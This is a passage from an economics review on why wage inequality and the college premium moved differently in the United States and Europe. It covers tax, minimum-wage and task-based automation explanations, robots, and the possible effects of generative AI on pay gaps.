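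Taxes may affect how much people invest in their own skills. *Taxation of Human Capital and Wage Inequality* (Guvenen, Kuruscu and Ozkan, 2014) starts from the fact that training lowers earnings now and raises them later. Suppose a worker gives up 100 in pay this year to earn 130 more in a later year. Under a flat 30 per cent tax, she loses 70 after tax and gains 91, so the training is worthwhile. If she is taxed at 20 per cent now but at 50 per cent on the extra pay, she loses 80 and gains 65, so it is not. Progressive taxes therefore discourage training, most of all among fast learners, whose pay would otherwise have grown the most. This makes wages more equal even before tax.

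Guvenen and colleagues fitted a model of this to American data and then gave it other countries' taxes and pensions. The United States had a wider 90/10 gap among men than continental Europe in the early 2000s, and these policies explained about half of the difference. They explained 84 per cent of the difference in the gap between the top and the middle, but only 24 per cent in the gap between the middle and the bottom, where Blau and Kahn had found most of the extra American inequality in the 1980s. Taxes are therefore a weaker explanation than pay floors for why low-paid Europeans did better.

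Guvenen and colleagues could compare changes over time only for the United States and Germany, because they lacked tax schedules from the early 1980s for the other countries. American income tax became much less progressive between 1983 and 2003, while German tax changed less. Combined with SBTC, these changes accounted for slightly more than all of the widening between the two countries. Doepke and Gaetani attribute nearly half of the US–German divergence in the college premium to job protection. The two studies measure different pay gaps, but the gaps overlap too much for the estimates to be added together. Each study also omits the other's mechanism and probably overstates the effect of its own.

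### Telling the theories apart

Since all these theories can produce a flatter premium outside the United States, the predictions that differ are more useful.

| What differed between countries | Prediction the other theories do not make | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Market for inventions | After a surge of graduates, the premium falls and then recovers | Fits the United States after 1970, but Britain's premium did not dip after 1993 |
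| Pay floors | Firms give low-paid workers equipment that American firms reserve for skilled ones | No direct evidence |
| Job protection | Less-educated workers stay longer with one employer where dismissal is costly | Found in a comparison of Germany and the United States |
| Timing of the switch to decentralised work | Graduates become less likely to be managers as their numbers grow | Found in Britain |
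| Physical capital | More capital per worker narrows the gap | Conflicts with the equipment model |
| Progressive taxes | Pay rises less steeply over a career, and pay gaps are narrower mainly above the middle | Found in a comparison of Germany and the United States |

Germany's 2015 minimum wage could provide the missing test of Acemoglu's pay-floor theory. If the theory is right, firms that had to raise wages should have spent more on equipment or training for their low-paid workers than similar firms that already paid above the minimum. Pay rose and employment stayed steady afterward, but both could have happened without any firm changing its technology, so the test requires firms' investment records.

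## Why did the model stop fitting the United States?

In the 1990s, the two-skill model began to fail in the United States too, although the explanations for Europe's flatter pay gaps all treat the American record as the normal effect of new technology.

### Inequality levelled off while computers spread

In 2002 Card and DiNardo pointed out that American wage inequality had risen mostly in the early 1980s rather than steadily. It barely changed between the late 1960s and 1980, and it levelled off by the end of the 1980s. The 90/10 gap widened by 17 per cent between 1979 and 1999, and 13 of those 17 points had come by 1984.

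Computers kept spreading after inequality stopped growing. Half of American workers used one at work by 1997, twice the share in 1984, and the internet grew from about one million host machines in 1992 to 100 million in 2000. Productivity growth sped up in the late 1990s, as one would expect from the spread of useful technology, but not in the early 1980s, when inequality was rising fastest.

Estimates of how much wage inequality rose in the 1990s depend on the survey. The one Card and DiNardo preferred, in which people report their current hourly or weekly pay, shows almost no change. The annual March survey, which most earlier researchers used, shows inequality rising by up to 5 per cent over the decade, far more slowly than in the early 1980s.

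### Pay gaps that moved the wrong way

The theory also has to specify which workers technology favours, and Card and DiNardo considered two versions. In one, which follows Juhn, Murphy and Pierce, technology raises the price of every kind of skill, so every pay gap between better-paid and worse-paid groups should widen. In the other, technology favours the groups that use computers most at work.

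| Pay gap | Prediction if every skill gains | Prediction if computer users gain | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, 1980s | Wider | Narrower for high-school graduates, wider for college graduates | Narrower for both |
| White and black workers, 1980s | Wider | Wider | Little change |
| College and high-school graduates, by age, 1980s and 1990s | Wider at every age | Slightly larger rise for young men than for older ones, no age difference for women | Much larger rise for the young |
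| Engineers and humanities graduates, 1980s | Wider | Wider | Narrower |

The wage gap between men and women shrank by about 15 percentage points between 1980 and 1992. Women used computers at work more than men did, which seems to fit the computer version of the theory, but among college graduates men used them more, and the gap shrank about as much for graduates as for everyone else. The wage gap between white and black men narrowed from 28 to 18 per cent in the 1970s and then stopped narrowing. Starting salaries in computer science and electrical engineering fell relative to those in the humanities just as the personal computer arrived, and recovered only in the late 1990s.

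These mismatches are weaker evidence than the timing. For example, women's pay rose partly because they were spending more years in work, which could have hidden an effect of technology that widened the pay gap with men. Card and DiNardo claimed only that SBTC cannot explain all the changes in wages by itself. The age pattern is a more serious problem for SBTC, because Card and Lemieux had already explained it by the supply of graduates in each generation. Once they allowed for that supply, the reward for a degree was about the same in the mid-1990s as in the mid-1970s, which leaves little for faster technological change to explain.

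Card and DiNardo suspected that the minimum wage explained much of the early jump. In 1979 the most common hourly wage among women with a high-school education was the federal minimum, $2.90. Over the next five years, consumer prices rose by 48 per cent and the minimum by only 15. A regression of the 90/10 gap on the real minimum wage accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variation in the gap between 1973 and 2000. But this is another correlation between two slow-moving series, as weak in principle as the link between computers and the college premium. A lower minimum wage also cannot explain why the gap between men and women shrank.

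### A workforce that became more varied

Rising within-group inequality had been part of the case for SBTC, because a rising price of unmeasured skill would widen pay differences among people of the same age and education. Lemieux (2005), in *Increasing Residual Wage Inequality*, pointed instead to the American workforce becoming older and better educated, since pay varies more among older and better-educated workers than among young ones with little schooling.

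Average wage inequality within groups can rise when the workforce shifts towards groups whose wages vary more, even if the variance within each group stays the same. Suppose the variance of log wages is 0.15 among young workers without degrees and 0.30 among experienced graduates. If the graduates grow from 20 to 40 per cent of the workforce, the average variance within groups rises from 0.18 to 0.21. Lemieux found that such composition effects accounted for a large part of the growth in within-group inequality between 1973 and 2003. He also found that the March survey overstates both the level and the growth of within-group inequality, because it does not directly record the wages of hourly-paid workers.

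Autor, Katz and Kearney (2008), in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality*, replied with data for 1963 to 2005. They found limited support for Card, DiNardo and Lemieux, whom they called revisionists. During the slowdown of the 1990s, they found, the gap between the top and the middle kept widening, but the gap between the middle and the bottom did not. *Rising Wage Inequality* reports that changes in the composition of the workforce in the 1990s mostly affected the lower half of the distribution, where they masked a narrowing of pay among comparable workers. The rise in inequality in the upper half came almost entirely from changes in pay itself.

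In their reply, Autor and colleagues kept a role for technology in the upper half of the wage distribution but gave up the simplest version of SBTC, in which a rising price of skill widens inequality in both halves. They proposed instead that computers help people who do abstract work and replace those who do routine work in middle-wage jobs, which leads to job polarisation.

Later evidence on within-group inequality is closer to Lemieux's view. Using data that follow the same people over time, Lochner, Park and Shin (2025) conclude in *The Evolution of Unobserved Skill Returns in the U.S.* that most of the growth in this inequality since the 1980s came from workers' skills becoming more spread out and more volatile. If so, economists who attributed that growth to a rising price of skill were mistaken.

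### The forecasts that failed

The two-skill model overpredicted growth in the graduate wage premium in the 1990s. Card and DiNardo's estimates for 1967 to 1990 resemble Katz and Murphy's, with demand adding 2.7 log points a year to the premium and each 1 per cent of extra relative supply of graduates subtracting 0.64. By their measure, that supply grew by 4.5 per cent a year until 1982 and by about 2.0 per cent afterwards, so the premium should have kept rising by about 1.4 log points a year, but its growth slowed. When Card and DiNardo added the 1990s to the data, the estimated effect of supply fell by more than half, to 0.30, and the demand trend fell by almost half, to 1.4 log points a year. The implied elasticity of substitution, σ, rose from about 1.6 to 3.3.

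Francis (2026), in *Specification Searching in the Race between Education and Technology*, reconstructed the forecasts and the later changes to the model. Autor, Katz and Kearney fitted the original model to 1963–1987. It predicted the premium well until 1992 but overpredicted it afterward, so they allowed the trend to slow in 1992. In Francis's replication for 1963 to 2005, σ is 2.7 without this break. With the break, σ is 1.6 and the trend falls from 2.9 to 1.9 log points a year. The break preserves the original elasticity by assuming an unexplained slowdown in demand. Comparisons with Europe that set σ near 1.5 depend on that choice, even when they stop in the mid-1990s.

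In their 2008 book *The Race between Education and Technology*, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz extended the model back to 1914. Their preferred version needed another break in 1959 and a correction for 1949, when unions and remaining wartime wage controls held pay gaps down. It implies that, to keep the premium constant, the relative supply of graduates would have had to grow by 1.5 per cent a year before 1959, 4.4 per cent a year until 1992 and 3.0 per cent a year after that. Francis objects that this contradicts the rest of the book, which argues that demand grew steadily throughout the century and that changes in supply explain the changes in the premium.

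The repaired model failed again after 2005, predicting a surge when the premium barely moved. Francis measures each failure by comparing the model's errors with those of a forecaster who always guesses the period's average premium. The model's errors are larger every time, by far the widest margin being after 2005. This benchmark is harsh because no real forecaster knows the average in advance, and it is hardest to beat when the premium stays flat. But the errors are also large in absolute terms. In *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025), a version fitted to 1961–1996 overshoots the 2023 premium by about 25 log points. It predicts that college graduates would earn roughly 120 per cent more than high-school graduates, but they actually earned about 71 per cent more.

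Katz accepted in 2025 that the model overpredicts the college wage premium in the 2020s. In his update, the premium rises until 2015 and then stays flat, and overall inequality narrows modestly. The premium fell by about 5 log points between 2022 and 2026, according to Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). Rising returns to education explain only 33 per cent of the growth in wage inequality after 2000, against 75 per cent in the two decades before. The other large component of the growth in inequality since 1980 is rising inequality among graduates, including the rise of the top one per cent, which a model with a single wage for all graduates cannot explain.

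Katz still attributes most of the premium's earlier rise to slower growth in the supply of educated workers. Average schooling rose by almost 0.8 years per decade of birth among Americans born from 1876 to 1951, but by only 0.27 years among those born from 1951 to 1993. He estimates that slower supply growth accounts for three quarters of the difference between the premium's path after 1980 and its path from 1939 to 1979, and faster demand growth for one quarter. Supply explains little of the plateau, however. As McKay notes, the growing number of graduates pushed the premium down about as much each year in the 1980s, when it was rising, as in the 2010s, when it was flat.

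### Why the premium flattened

Bengali and colleagues attribute the plateau mainly to slower SBTC. They estimated the model separately for 1961–1996 and 1997–2023. They also divided workers into 16 groups by age and sex, because women's share of graduate workers had grown from under 40 per cent in the early 1960s to about half. The trend that represents SBTC fell from 2.0 to 0.5 log points a year between the two periods. The estimate of σ rose from 2.5 to 6.0, so high-school graduates had become better substitutes for college graduates. If supply grows by 2 per cent a year, the premium rises by 1.2 log points a year under the early estimates and by 0.2 under the later ones.

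The later estimate of σ is very uncertain, since two standard errors either way give a range from about 3 to nearly 40. In Bengali and colleagues' preferred version, which lets both effects change gradually, a larger supply of graduates even raises the premium after about 2005. This contradicts the theory, and they advise against reading much into it. Their most useful evidence, which comes from outside the model, is that the number of online job advertisements asking for a college degree has fallen since 2010 relative to the number asking for a high-school diploma. The Cleveland Fed (2025) also finds that graduates' productivity relative to other workers stopped growing around 2000.

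Neither finding explains why demand slowed. Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argued in 2016 that firms needed many people with cognitive skills to build and install information technology, but fewer to run it. In their account, demand for such skills therefore peaked around 2000 and then fell, and graduates moved into jobs that less-educated people used to do. Bengali and colleagues' data partly fit this account, because graduates' real earnings began to fall around 2000 and recovered only after the 2007–2009 recession. Katz describes the 2000s as a puzzle, in which demand for cognitive skill slowed but the reward for combining it with social skill rose.

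Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) generalise the idea in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*. In their model, graduates learn new technologies faster than other workers, but lose this advantage as each technology becomes standardised and easier to use. The premium therefore depends on how many of the technologies in use are new. It can rise and fall even if each technology is no more skill-biased than the last.

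To measure this, they traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job advertisements. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) summarises the results. When a technology is new, 57 per cent of jobs involving it require a degree, but 80 years later only 34 per cent do. If one job in five involves a new technology and the rest involve old ones, about 39 per cent of all jobs require a degree. If two in five involve a new technology, 43 per cent do. The number of new technologies was 25 to 30 a year before 1970, peaked near 250 a year in the late 1980s and fell to about 100 by the mid-2000s.

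Given this wave, the model produces a 32 per cent rise in the premium between 1980 and 2010, which then begins to reverse. It also accounts for about half of the extra rise among young workers, who learn new technologies faster than older ones. This is the most promising of the diagnoses, because it derives the slowdown from counts of technologies instead of inferring it from wages. But in an earlier version, *New Technologies and the College Premium*, Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2025) estimate that demand for graduates grew by 105 log points after 1980. The pace of new technology accounts for only a quarter of that growth, and the rest is a residual of the kind Katz and Murphy used.

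Two other diagnoses imply a smaller slowdown in demand since the 1990s. *The Race Between Education, Technology, and Institutions* (Vogel 2022) adds the minimum wage and employers' power over pay to the two-skill model. This improves the model's forecasts and, Katz notes, makes the slowdown smaller. *Wages and Employment*, by Bowlus, Bozkurt and colleagues, found that the model forecast well after allowing for differences in skill between generations of graduates.

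James Galbraith, an economist who has long rejected the theory, argues in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Labor Day 2025* (2025) that nobody has good evidence for either a hidden glut of graduates or a slowdown in technology. He concludes that the theory was wrong from the start and that politics and the state of the economy determine pay. He overstates his case, because the job advertisements and technology counts are evidence of a slowdown. But his objection applies to any diagnosis that infers a slowdown only from the premium that the slowdown is meant to explain.

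### Was the original fit an accident?

Francis also questions whether the model ever fitted for the right reasons. He calculates that, in Goldin and Katz's preferred equation, the relative supply of graduates accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in the premium, and the trend and its breaks for about 80 per cent. These shares measure how closely each variable follows the premium, not the size of its effect, but they do show that the close fit owes much more to the breaks than to the mechanism the book stresses.

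His more serious criticism is that the regressions are spurious. The premium and the supply of graduates both drift over decades, and unrelated series that drift, such as cinema ticket prices and the number of lawyers, often look closely related. If the relationship is real, the premium should move back towards the level the equation predicts after straying from it, which economists call cointegration. Francis tested for cointegration on annual data for 1963 to 2023 and for Katz and Murphy's original years, and did not find it. Joseph Richardson got much the same result in 2025 with data up to 2017.

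Francis then looked at year-to-year changes, which removes the drift. A 1 per cent increase in relative supply went with a 0.05 per cent fall in the premium, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Katz and Murphy had estimated a fall of 0.7 per cent.

With only 61 yearly observations, these tests could easily miss a real relationship, as Francis acknowledges. Supply changes little from one year to the next, and some of the measured change is sampling error, which pushes the estimate towards zero. Pay may also take several years to respond. The yearly figures do rule out a quick effect anywhere near 0.7. Comparisons between age groups are less affected by these problems, because researchers can remove whatever happened to all groups in a given year. Bengali and colleagues did this and still found a smaller premium in the groups where graduates had become more plentiful, but it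 fell by only about 0.1 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in supply.

Econ Journal Watch (2026) published the critique and invited the economists Francis criticised to reply in a later issue. Katz had conceded the forecasting failure the year before, but maintained that the framework remains relevant if economists modify it.

### Can a repaired model still be wrong?

If researchers can change the demand trend whenever a forecast fails, no movement in the premium can contradict the model. Suppose σ is 1.6 and the supply of graduates grows by 2 per cent a year. If the premium stays flat, the model implies that demand pushed it up by about 1.3 log points a year. If the premium rises by one log point a year, the model implies that demand pushed it up by about 2.3. Card and DiNardo warned in 2002 that without an independent measure of skill bias, SBTC becomes a "purely descriptive device".

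Data can prove the model wrong again once a measured variable replaces the trend. Krusell and colleagues used the stock of equipment, Vogel uses the minimum wage, and Hassan and colleagues use the number of new technologies. The 2025 version of their paper predicts that the premium will fall halfway back to its long-run level by 2080 unless the pace of invention changes.

Within the United States, new technologies reach big cities first. The most common technology in job advertisements is 34 years old in the densest places and 48 years old in the less dense half. They calculate that this slower spread explains about 6 log points of the gap between the premium's rise in dense areas and its smaller rise elsewhere from 1980 to 2005. By their theory, a European country that adopted technology late should likewise have had a smaller and later rise. But a lag as long as the one between New York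 and rural America would explain only a small part of the difference between the rising American premium and the flat German one.

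## Does a model of automated tasks do better?

In the two-skill model, much of the rise in the college premium comes from a trend that nobody observes directly. Since the early 2000s, many economists have instead used a task model, in which machines take over some of the tasks that workers do. The task model can account for the fall in less-educated Americans' real wages, which was hard to explain with the two-skill model. It has done less to explain why pay gaps grew so little in much of Europe.

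### How losing a task lowers pay

Making a smartphone takes design, assembly, advertising, delivery and many other tasks. In the task model, firms give each task to the worker or machine that can do it at the lowest cost. A graduate may assemble phones a tenth faster than a school-leaver, but if her wage is twice as high, the firm will use her for design instead. Each group's pay then depends on total output, the number of workers in the group, and the group's share of the tasks.

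Suppose production takes ten tasks, and firms spend a tenth of their revenue on each. Forty less-educated workers do four of the tasks, twenty graduates do three, and machines do three. Then a new machine takes over one of the less-educated workers' tasks and does it 30 per cent more cheaply. That task accounted for a tenth of spending, so output rises by about 3 per cent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
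| Output per hour | $2,400 | $2,472 |
| Tasks done by less-educated workers, graduates and machines | 4, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 4 |
| Hourly pay of a less-educated worker | $24.00 | $18.54 |
| Hourly pay of a graduate | $36.00 | $37.08 |

The less-educated workers now share the revenue from three tasks instead of four, which cuts their pay by a quarter. The rise in output raises it by only 3 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *A task-based approach to inequality*, call these the displacement effect and the productivity effect. The college premium doubles from 50 to 100 per cent, although graduates do the same work as before.

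The two-skill model can produce such a fall in real wages only through an unexplained rise in α, the share of work that goes to skilled workers. A tool that merely made graduates 20 per cent more productive at all their tasks would raise output in the example by about 6 per cent, and everybody's pay by the same. The task model adds a term to the older equation for changes in who does which tasks:

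change in ln(premium) = −(1/σ) × change in ln(H/L) + ((σ − 1)/σ) × change in ln(Ah/Al) + (1/λ) × change in ln(graduates' task share / other workers' task share)

The first two terms are the effects of education and of skill-augmenting technology, as before. The last is the effect of reallocating tasks, where λ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In the example, λ is 1 and the less-educated workers' share falls from 0.4 to 0.3, so the premium rises by 29 log points.

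Workers would keep their $24 only if output rose by a third. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that the automation most likely to hurt workers is "so-so" automation, which saves firms very little. A machine barely cheaper than the people it replaces still takes over their task but adds almost nothing to output.

Two other things reduce the loss of pay. Employers may create new tasks for people, such as servicing the new machines. If the less-educated workers in the example got one new task, they would do four of eleven tasks, and their pay would recover to about $22.50 even if output rose no further. Displaced workers also compete for tasks that other groups do, which spreads the loss. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate from American data that a group bears about 45 per cent of a fall in demand for its work, and other groups bear the rest.

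### Routine work and the middle of the pay scale

The model does not determine which workers' tasks machines will take over. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, proposed an answer for computers. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine, and so is much bookkeeping. Driving through city traffic was not, because at the time nobody could write down the rules that drivers follow.

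In their model, computers replace workers in routine tasks and make problem-solving and complex communication more valuable. For example, a lawyer who can search more cases in a day gives better advice. Firms will not pay a person more for routine work than a computer would cost to do the same amount, so pay for routine work falls as computing gets cheaper. People who are nearly as good at non-routine work switch to it, and graduates gain because they are better at it than at routine work.

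Autor and colleagues tested this by matching the US government's descriptions of what each occupation involves with census and survey data on workers from 1960 to 1998. Routine work began to decline in the 1970s, and the industries that computerised fastest moved away from it fastest. In the 1960s, before most firms had computers, the same industries showed little shift. The change also occurred among workers at every level of schooling, so a better-educated workforce cannot be the main reason for it. They estimated that these changes in tasks could explain 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name.

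Routine jobs in factories and offices mostly paid middling wages. If computers eliminate them, employment should grow at the top and bottom of the pay scale relative to the middle, which economists call job polarisation. In *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, Acemoglu and Autor (2010) model this with three groups of workers and a range of tasks from simple to complex. The most skilled do the complex tasks, the least skilled do the simple ones, and the middle group does the rest. When machines take over tasks in the middle, that group loses pay relative to both of the others, and some of its members move into simpler jobs. The gap between the top and the middle can then widen while the gap between the middle and the bottom narrows, roughly as happened in the United States in the 1990s, whereas a single rising price of skill would widen both gaps.

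### How much of American inequality does automation explain?

In 2022 Acemoglu and Restrepo published a way to measure how many tasks each group of workers had lost. Acemoglu and colleagues later updated it for 500 groups of Americans, defined by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the country. For each group the measure adds up, over all industries,

(share of the group's pay that comes from the industry) × (how far the group specialises in the industry's routine jobs) × (percentage fall in labour's share of the industry's income due to automation)

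Suppose a group of men earns 40 per cent of its pay in car plants and the rest in shops. Automation has cut labour's share by 20 per cent in car plants and by 5 per cent in shops. The group is one and a half times as likely as the average car worker to hold a routine job, but only as likely as the average shop worker. Car plants then add 0.4 × 1.5 × 20, or 12 points, to the group's task loss, and shops add 0.6 × 1 × 5, or 3 points, so the group has lost 15 per cent of its tasks.

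Because nobody can directly observe how much automation has reduced labour's share, Acemoglu and colleagues predict the reduction from each industry's use of industrial robots, specialised machinery and specialised software. Together, these account for half of the variation in labour's share across industries. By this measure, Americans without degrees lost 20 to 30 per cent of their tasks between 1980 and 2016, while graduates lost few.

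Groups that lost more tasks to automation had lower wage growth. Task loss alone accounts for 55 to 68 per cent of the differences in wage growth across the 500 groups, depending on which other influences the calculation allows for. Differences between education levels, which would capture a technology that made all graduates more productive, explain very little more once the calculation includes lost tasks. The result also holds after controlling for offshoring, Chinese imports, minimum wages and union coverage.

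A fuller calculation includes the effects on output and the competition between groups for tasks. It attributes 55 per cent of the changes in relative wages to automation and another 9 per cent to new tasks, which went mostly to educated workers. Automation lowered the real wages of high-school graduates by about 4 per cent and those of people who had not finished high school by about 8 per cent, while raising those of college graduates by about 18 per cent. The average wage rose by only about 4 per cent.

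These figures do not cover within-group inequality, which accounts for most of the variation in American wages.

### What the task model leaves unexplained

The 55 per cent refers to changes in pay. Automation explains a much smaller share of the growth in demand for skill, because the number of graduates rose over the same years and demand had to grow faster than supply. Suppose the graduate premium rose by 20 log points, but the extra graduates alone would have lowered it by 60. Demand must then have raised it by 80. If automation contributed 11 of those 80 points, it explains more than half of the rise in the premium but only about a seventh of the rise in demand.

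Acemoglu and colleagues find that automation explains 14.5 per cent of the shift in demand between groups of workers since 1980 and new tasks explain another 2 per cent, while about 82 per cent is unexplained. They call this the missing technology puzzle. With the task model, economists can therefore measure part of what used to be a residual, but most of that residual remains.

A second problem is that hours of work fell by more than the model predicts. In a competitive labour market with standard elasticities, a 10 per cent fall in demand for a group's work should lower its wages by at most 10 per cent and its hours by at most 5 per cent. The estimated falls are about 12.5 per cent for wages and 14 per cent for hours. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that the assumption of competition is wrong. If some workers earned more than they could get elsewhere, firms had an extra reason to automate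 their jobs, and those workers lost more when it happened.

Before these estimates appeared, Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013), in *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*, had objected that changes in occupations do not match the timing of changes in pay. Middle-wage occupations have been shrinking since at least 1950, but inequality began to rise only at the end of the 1970s. In the 2000s, low-paid occupations grew while middle- and high-paid occupations stayed flat, so polarisation had stopped.

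Acemoglu and Restrepo answer the first point by estimating that new tasks made up for those workers lost in the four decades after the Second World War, but that from the 1980s workers lost tasks faster and new ones no longer kept up. This result depends on how new tasks are measured, which Acemoglu and Restrepo do using changes in labour's share of income. When Acemoglu and colleagues count new job titles instead, they find that American workers gained about as many tasks as they lost between 1980 and 2016, though the gains went disproportionately to educated workers.

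Mishel and colleagues also examined how polarisation should affect pay. If computers raise demand for an occupation, its share of employment and its wages should both rise. Decade by decade, they found little or no connection between changes in employment share and changes in wages. Low-paid service jobs, which some economists thought explained the recovery of pay at the bottom, had their wage gains in the late 1990s, when their share of employment was flat. Most of their employment growth came in the 2000s, when their wages were falling.

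This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which demand for whole occupations drives wages, but weaker evidence against the version with groups of workers. An occupation's average pay also depends on who stays in it, as with the accounting clerks, whose pay rose while their numbers fell. Following groups defined by age, sex and schooling avoids most of this problem, because people cannot leave such a group when a machine takes over their work.

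Mishel and colleagues also found that a large and growing part of the rise in inequality occurred within detailed occupations, among people with the same job title. This is harder to explain with a model of automated tasks. Some of these people may have lost tasks that others kept, but neither occupation-level nor group-level data can show whether they did.

### Jobs changed alike in Europe, but pay did not

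Jobs polarised in Europe as well as in the United States. Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons reported in 2014 that employment had shifted from middle-paid jobs to high-paid and low-paid ones across 16 European countries. Wage trends in those countries differed a good deal. Labour's share of income also fell in several industrial countries from the 1980s, especially in manufacturing, as the model predicts when machines take over tasks.

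The occupational evidence suggests that routine work declined in Europe too, so a lack of automation is unlikely to explain Europe's flatter pay gaps. This evidence covers whole economies, while the earlier evidence on skill upgrading came mainly from manufacturing and left out several large continental countries.

The task model also makes the German record less puzzling. Acemoglu and colleagues note that in the social security records Dustmann, Ludsteck and Schönberg used, people with an apprenticeship or a degree earned increasingly more than those with neither, while graduates' lead over former apprentices did not change. A survey that combines apprentices with untrained workers would show a flat college premium and miss the growing gap between those two groups. The records do not show why untrained workers fell behind, but this would happen if machines took over their tasks and not those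 of trained machinists and clerks.

### More robots, smaller pay gaps

Robots are a harder test of the model because researchers can count them. Germany and Japan have long used more industrial robots per worker than the United States, yet their pay gaps widened less. Acemoglu and colleagues use robot adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States to predict which American industries would automate. If the number of robots determined inequality, it should have increased more in the countries with more robots.

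The effects on employment also differed between countries. In the United States, the areas and workers most exposed to robots lost jobs and pay. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found tiny effects on local labour markets in Germany, and a study of Japan found neutral or positive effects on employment. Firms in Denmark, the Netherlands and Spain that installed robots paid more and employed more people afterwards. But these firms were usually more productive already, their blue-collar workers lost earnings, and competitors without robots cut jobs, so the firms' gains do not show that workers as a whole gained.

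One possible explanation is the reason firms bought the robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo have linked high robot use in Germany and Japan to ageing, which makes middle-aged production workers scarce. A firm that buys a welding robot because its welders are retiring may displace nobody. In the earlier example, forty workers shared three tasks after the machine arrived, and their pay fell by almost a quarter. If ten had retired, the remaining thirty would have shared the three tasks and lost far less.

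Wage-setting is another possible explanation. Union contracts may have kept the pay of displaced workers from falling and, by making their work expensive, may also have encouraged firms to buy robots, so high robot use and narrow pay gaps could have the same cause. Acemoglu and colleagues think it possible that institutions limited how far automation widened European pay gaps, but as of 2025 they knew of no systematic study of the question.

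### What robots did to European incomes

The closest thing to such a study is *Automation and Income Inequality in Europe* (Doorley, Gromadzki and colleagues, 2023), which covers 14 countries between 2006 and 2018, when their number of industrial robots grew by more than 80 per cent. Doorley and colleagues divided each country's workers into 30 groups by age, sex and education. They estimated each group's exposure to automation much as Acemoglu and Restrepo had, but used the number of robots per worker, adjusted for the growth of the industry, instead of the fall in labour's share.

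An industry might buy robots because its workers are already scarce or its sales are growing, and either could affect wages directly. To reduce this problem, Doorley and colleagues predicted each group's exposure from the spread of robots in five other European countries. Hourly wages and employment grew more slowly in the more exposed groups, as in the United States. The effects were moderate and did not depend on differences in minimum wage policy.

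Wages fell relatively more than employment did. Krugman's hypothesis predicts the reverse for Europe, where pay is rigid and employment should adjust instead. But nine of the 14 countries are in eastern Europe, where unions are mostly weaker, so the result may be weak evidence about France or Sweden. The study leaves out southern Europe because of the severe recession there.

Doorley and colleagues then calculated how much robots had changed the distribution of household income. They adjusted each person's wages and chance of employment to what they would have been if robot use had stayed at its 2006 level, and used a model of each country's tax and benefit rules to work out the resulting incomes. In most countries, robots had raised the Gini index of household income by less than 1 per cent of its 2018 level. The index is 0 when all households have the same income and 1 when a single household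 has everything, so in a country with an index of 0.30, the increase was less than 0.003. Hungary's index rose by almost 20 per cent over the same period, so robots cannot have been the main cause of that increase.

Benefits absorbed most of the loss, and taxes played a minor role. This result explains why automation hardly changed European living standards, but not why Europe's wages are flatter, because the 90/10 gap and the college premium measure pay and exclude benefits.

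### Solved or moved?

The task model changes the cross-country puzzle but does not solve it. The two-skill model left economists to explain why the same technology raised the college premium in the United States but not in Germany. Under the task model, they must explain why the disappearance of routine work reduced pay more for American workers than for German ones. This question is easier to investigate because researchers can count tasks, robots and job titles. The model also allows for several answers, since countries may differ in which workers lost tasks, how many new tasks replaced the lost ones, and how far displaced workers' pay could fall.

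That flexibility is a weakness until someone measures these differences. A direct test would compare across countries how much pay workers lost, relative to other workers, for each tenth of their tasks that machines took over. In the United States they lost about 12 per cent. The European estimates use robots per worker, which researchers cannot convert into a share of tasks without further assumptions. They also start in 2006, more than two decades after American and European pay gaps began to diverge, and they leave out office software, which replaced much of clerks' routine work but on which most European countries have poor data.

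## Is generative AI widening or narrowing the pay gap?

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, computer code or images on request. It drafts reports, writes programs and summarises court cases, which firms usually give to graduates, whereas robots and earlier office software mostly took over routine tasks that graduates seldom did. The task model therefore predicts that generative AI could narrow the college premium, and the American premium has fallen since 2022. AI probably explains part of the fall, but nobody has yet shown how much. Pay gaps among graduates may be widening at the same time, because people in junior jobs seem to be losing most.

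### What the models predict

*Artificial Intelligence and the Skill Premium* (Bloom, Prettner and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which robots do the same tasks as less-skilled workers and AI does the same tasks as graduates. More AI replaces graduates directly, but it also makes the kind of work graduates do cheaper, so firms buy somewhat less of other people's work. The skill premium, the pay gap between graduates and other workers, falls as long as AI can replace graduates more easily than graduates' work can replace other workers'.

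Bloom and colleagues illustrate this with an example that assumes an elasticity of substitution of 2 between AI and graduates and 1.5 between the two kinds of work. Without AI, graduates earn twice as much as other workers. They earn 1.62 times as much once firms own AI worth as much as their industrial robots, about $17 billion, and 1.52 times as much once the AI is worth twice that, about $35 billion. The size of the fall means little because it depends on a weight for AI that Bloom and colleagues chose rather than estimated. Technology companies have since spent many times $35 billion on AI, and the graduate pay premium has fallen much less than in the example.

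Even the direction of AI's effect on the graduate wage premium depends on σ, the disputed elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers. If σ is 4, as some recent estimates suggest, AI that replaces graduates would widen the premium if the elasticity of substitution between AI and graduates is only 2.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers into those AI replaces and those it depends on. In a simplified version of its model, an hour of an engineer's time produces AI that does as much as three hours of a translator's. If firms use both, the engineer's hour must cost the same as the translator's three, so the engineer earns three times the translator's wage. If AI improves enough to do as much as four hours of translation, the engineer earns four times as much. Training more engineers does not narrow the gap while any translators still have work, because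 the extra engineers only produce more AI. In the two-skill model, by contrast, a larger supply of skilled workers always lowers their relative pay. Since most engineers and translators have degrees, the gap between them could widen while the college premium falls.

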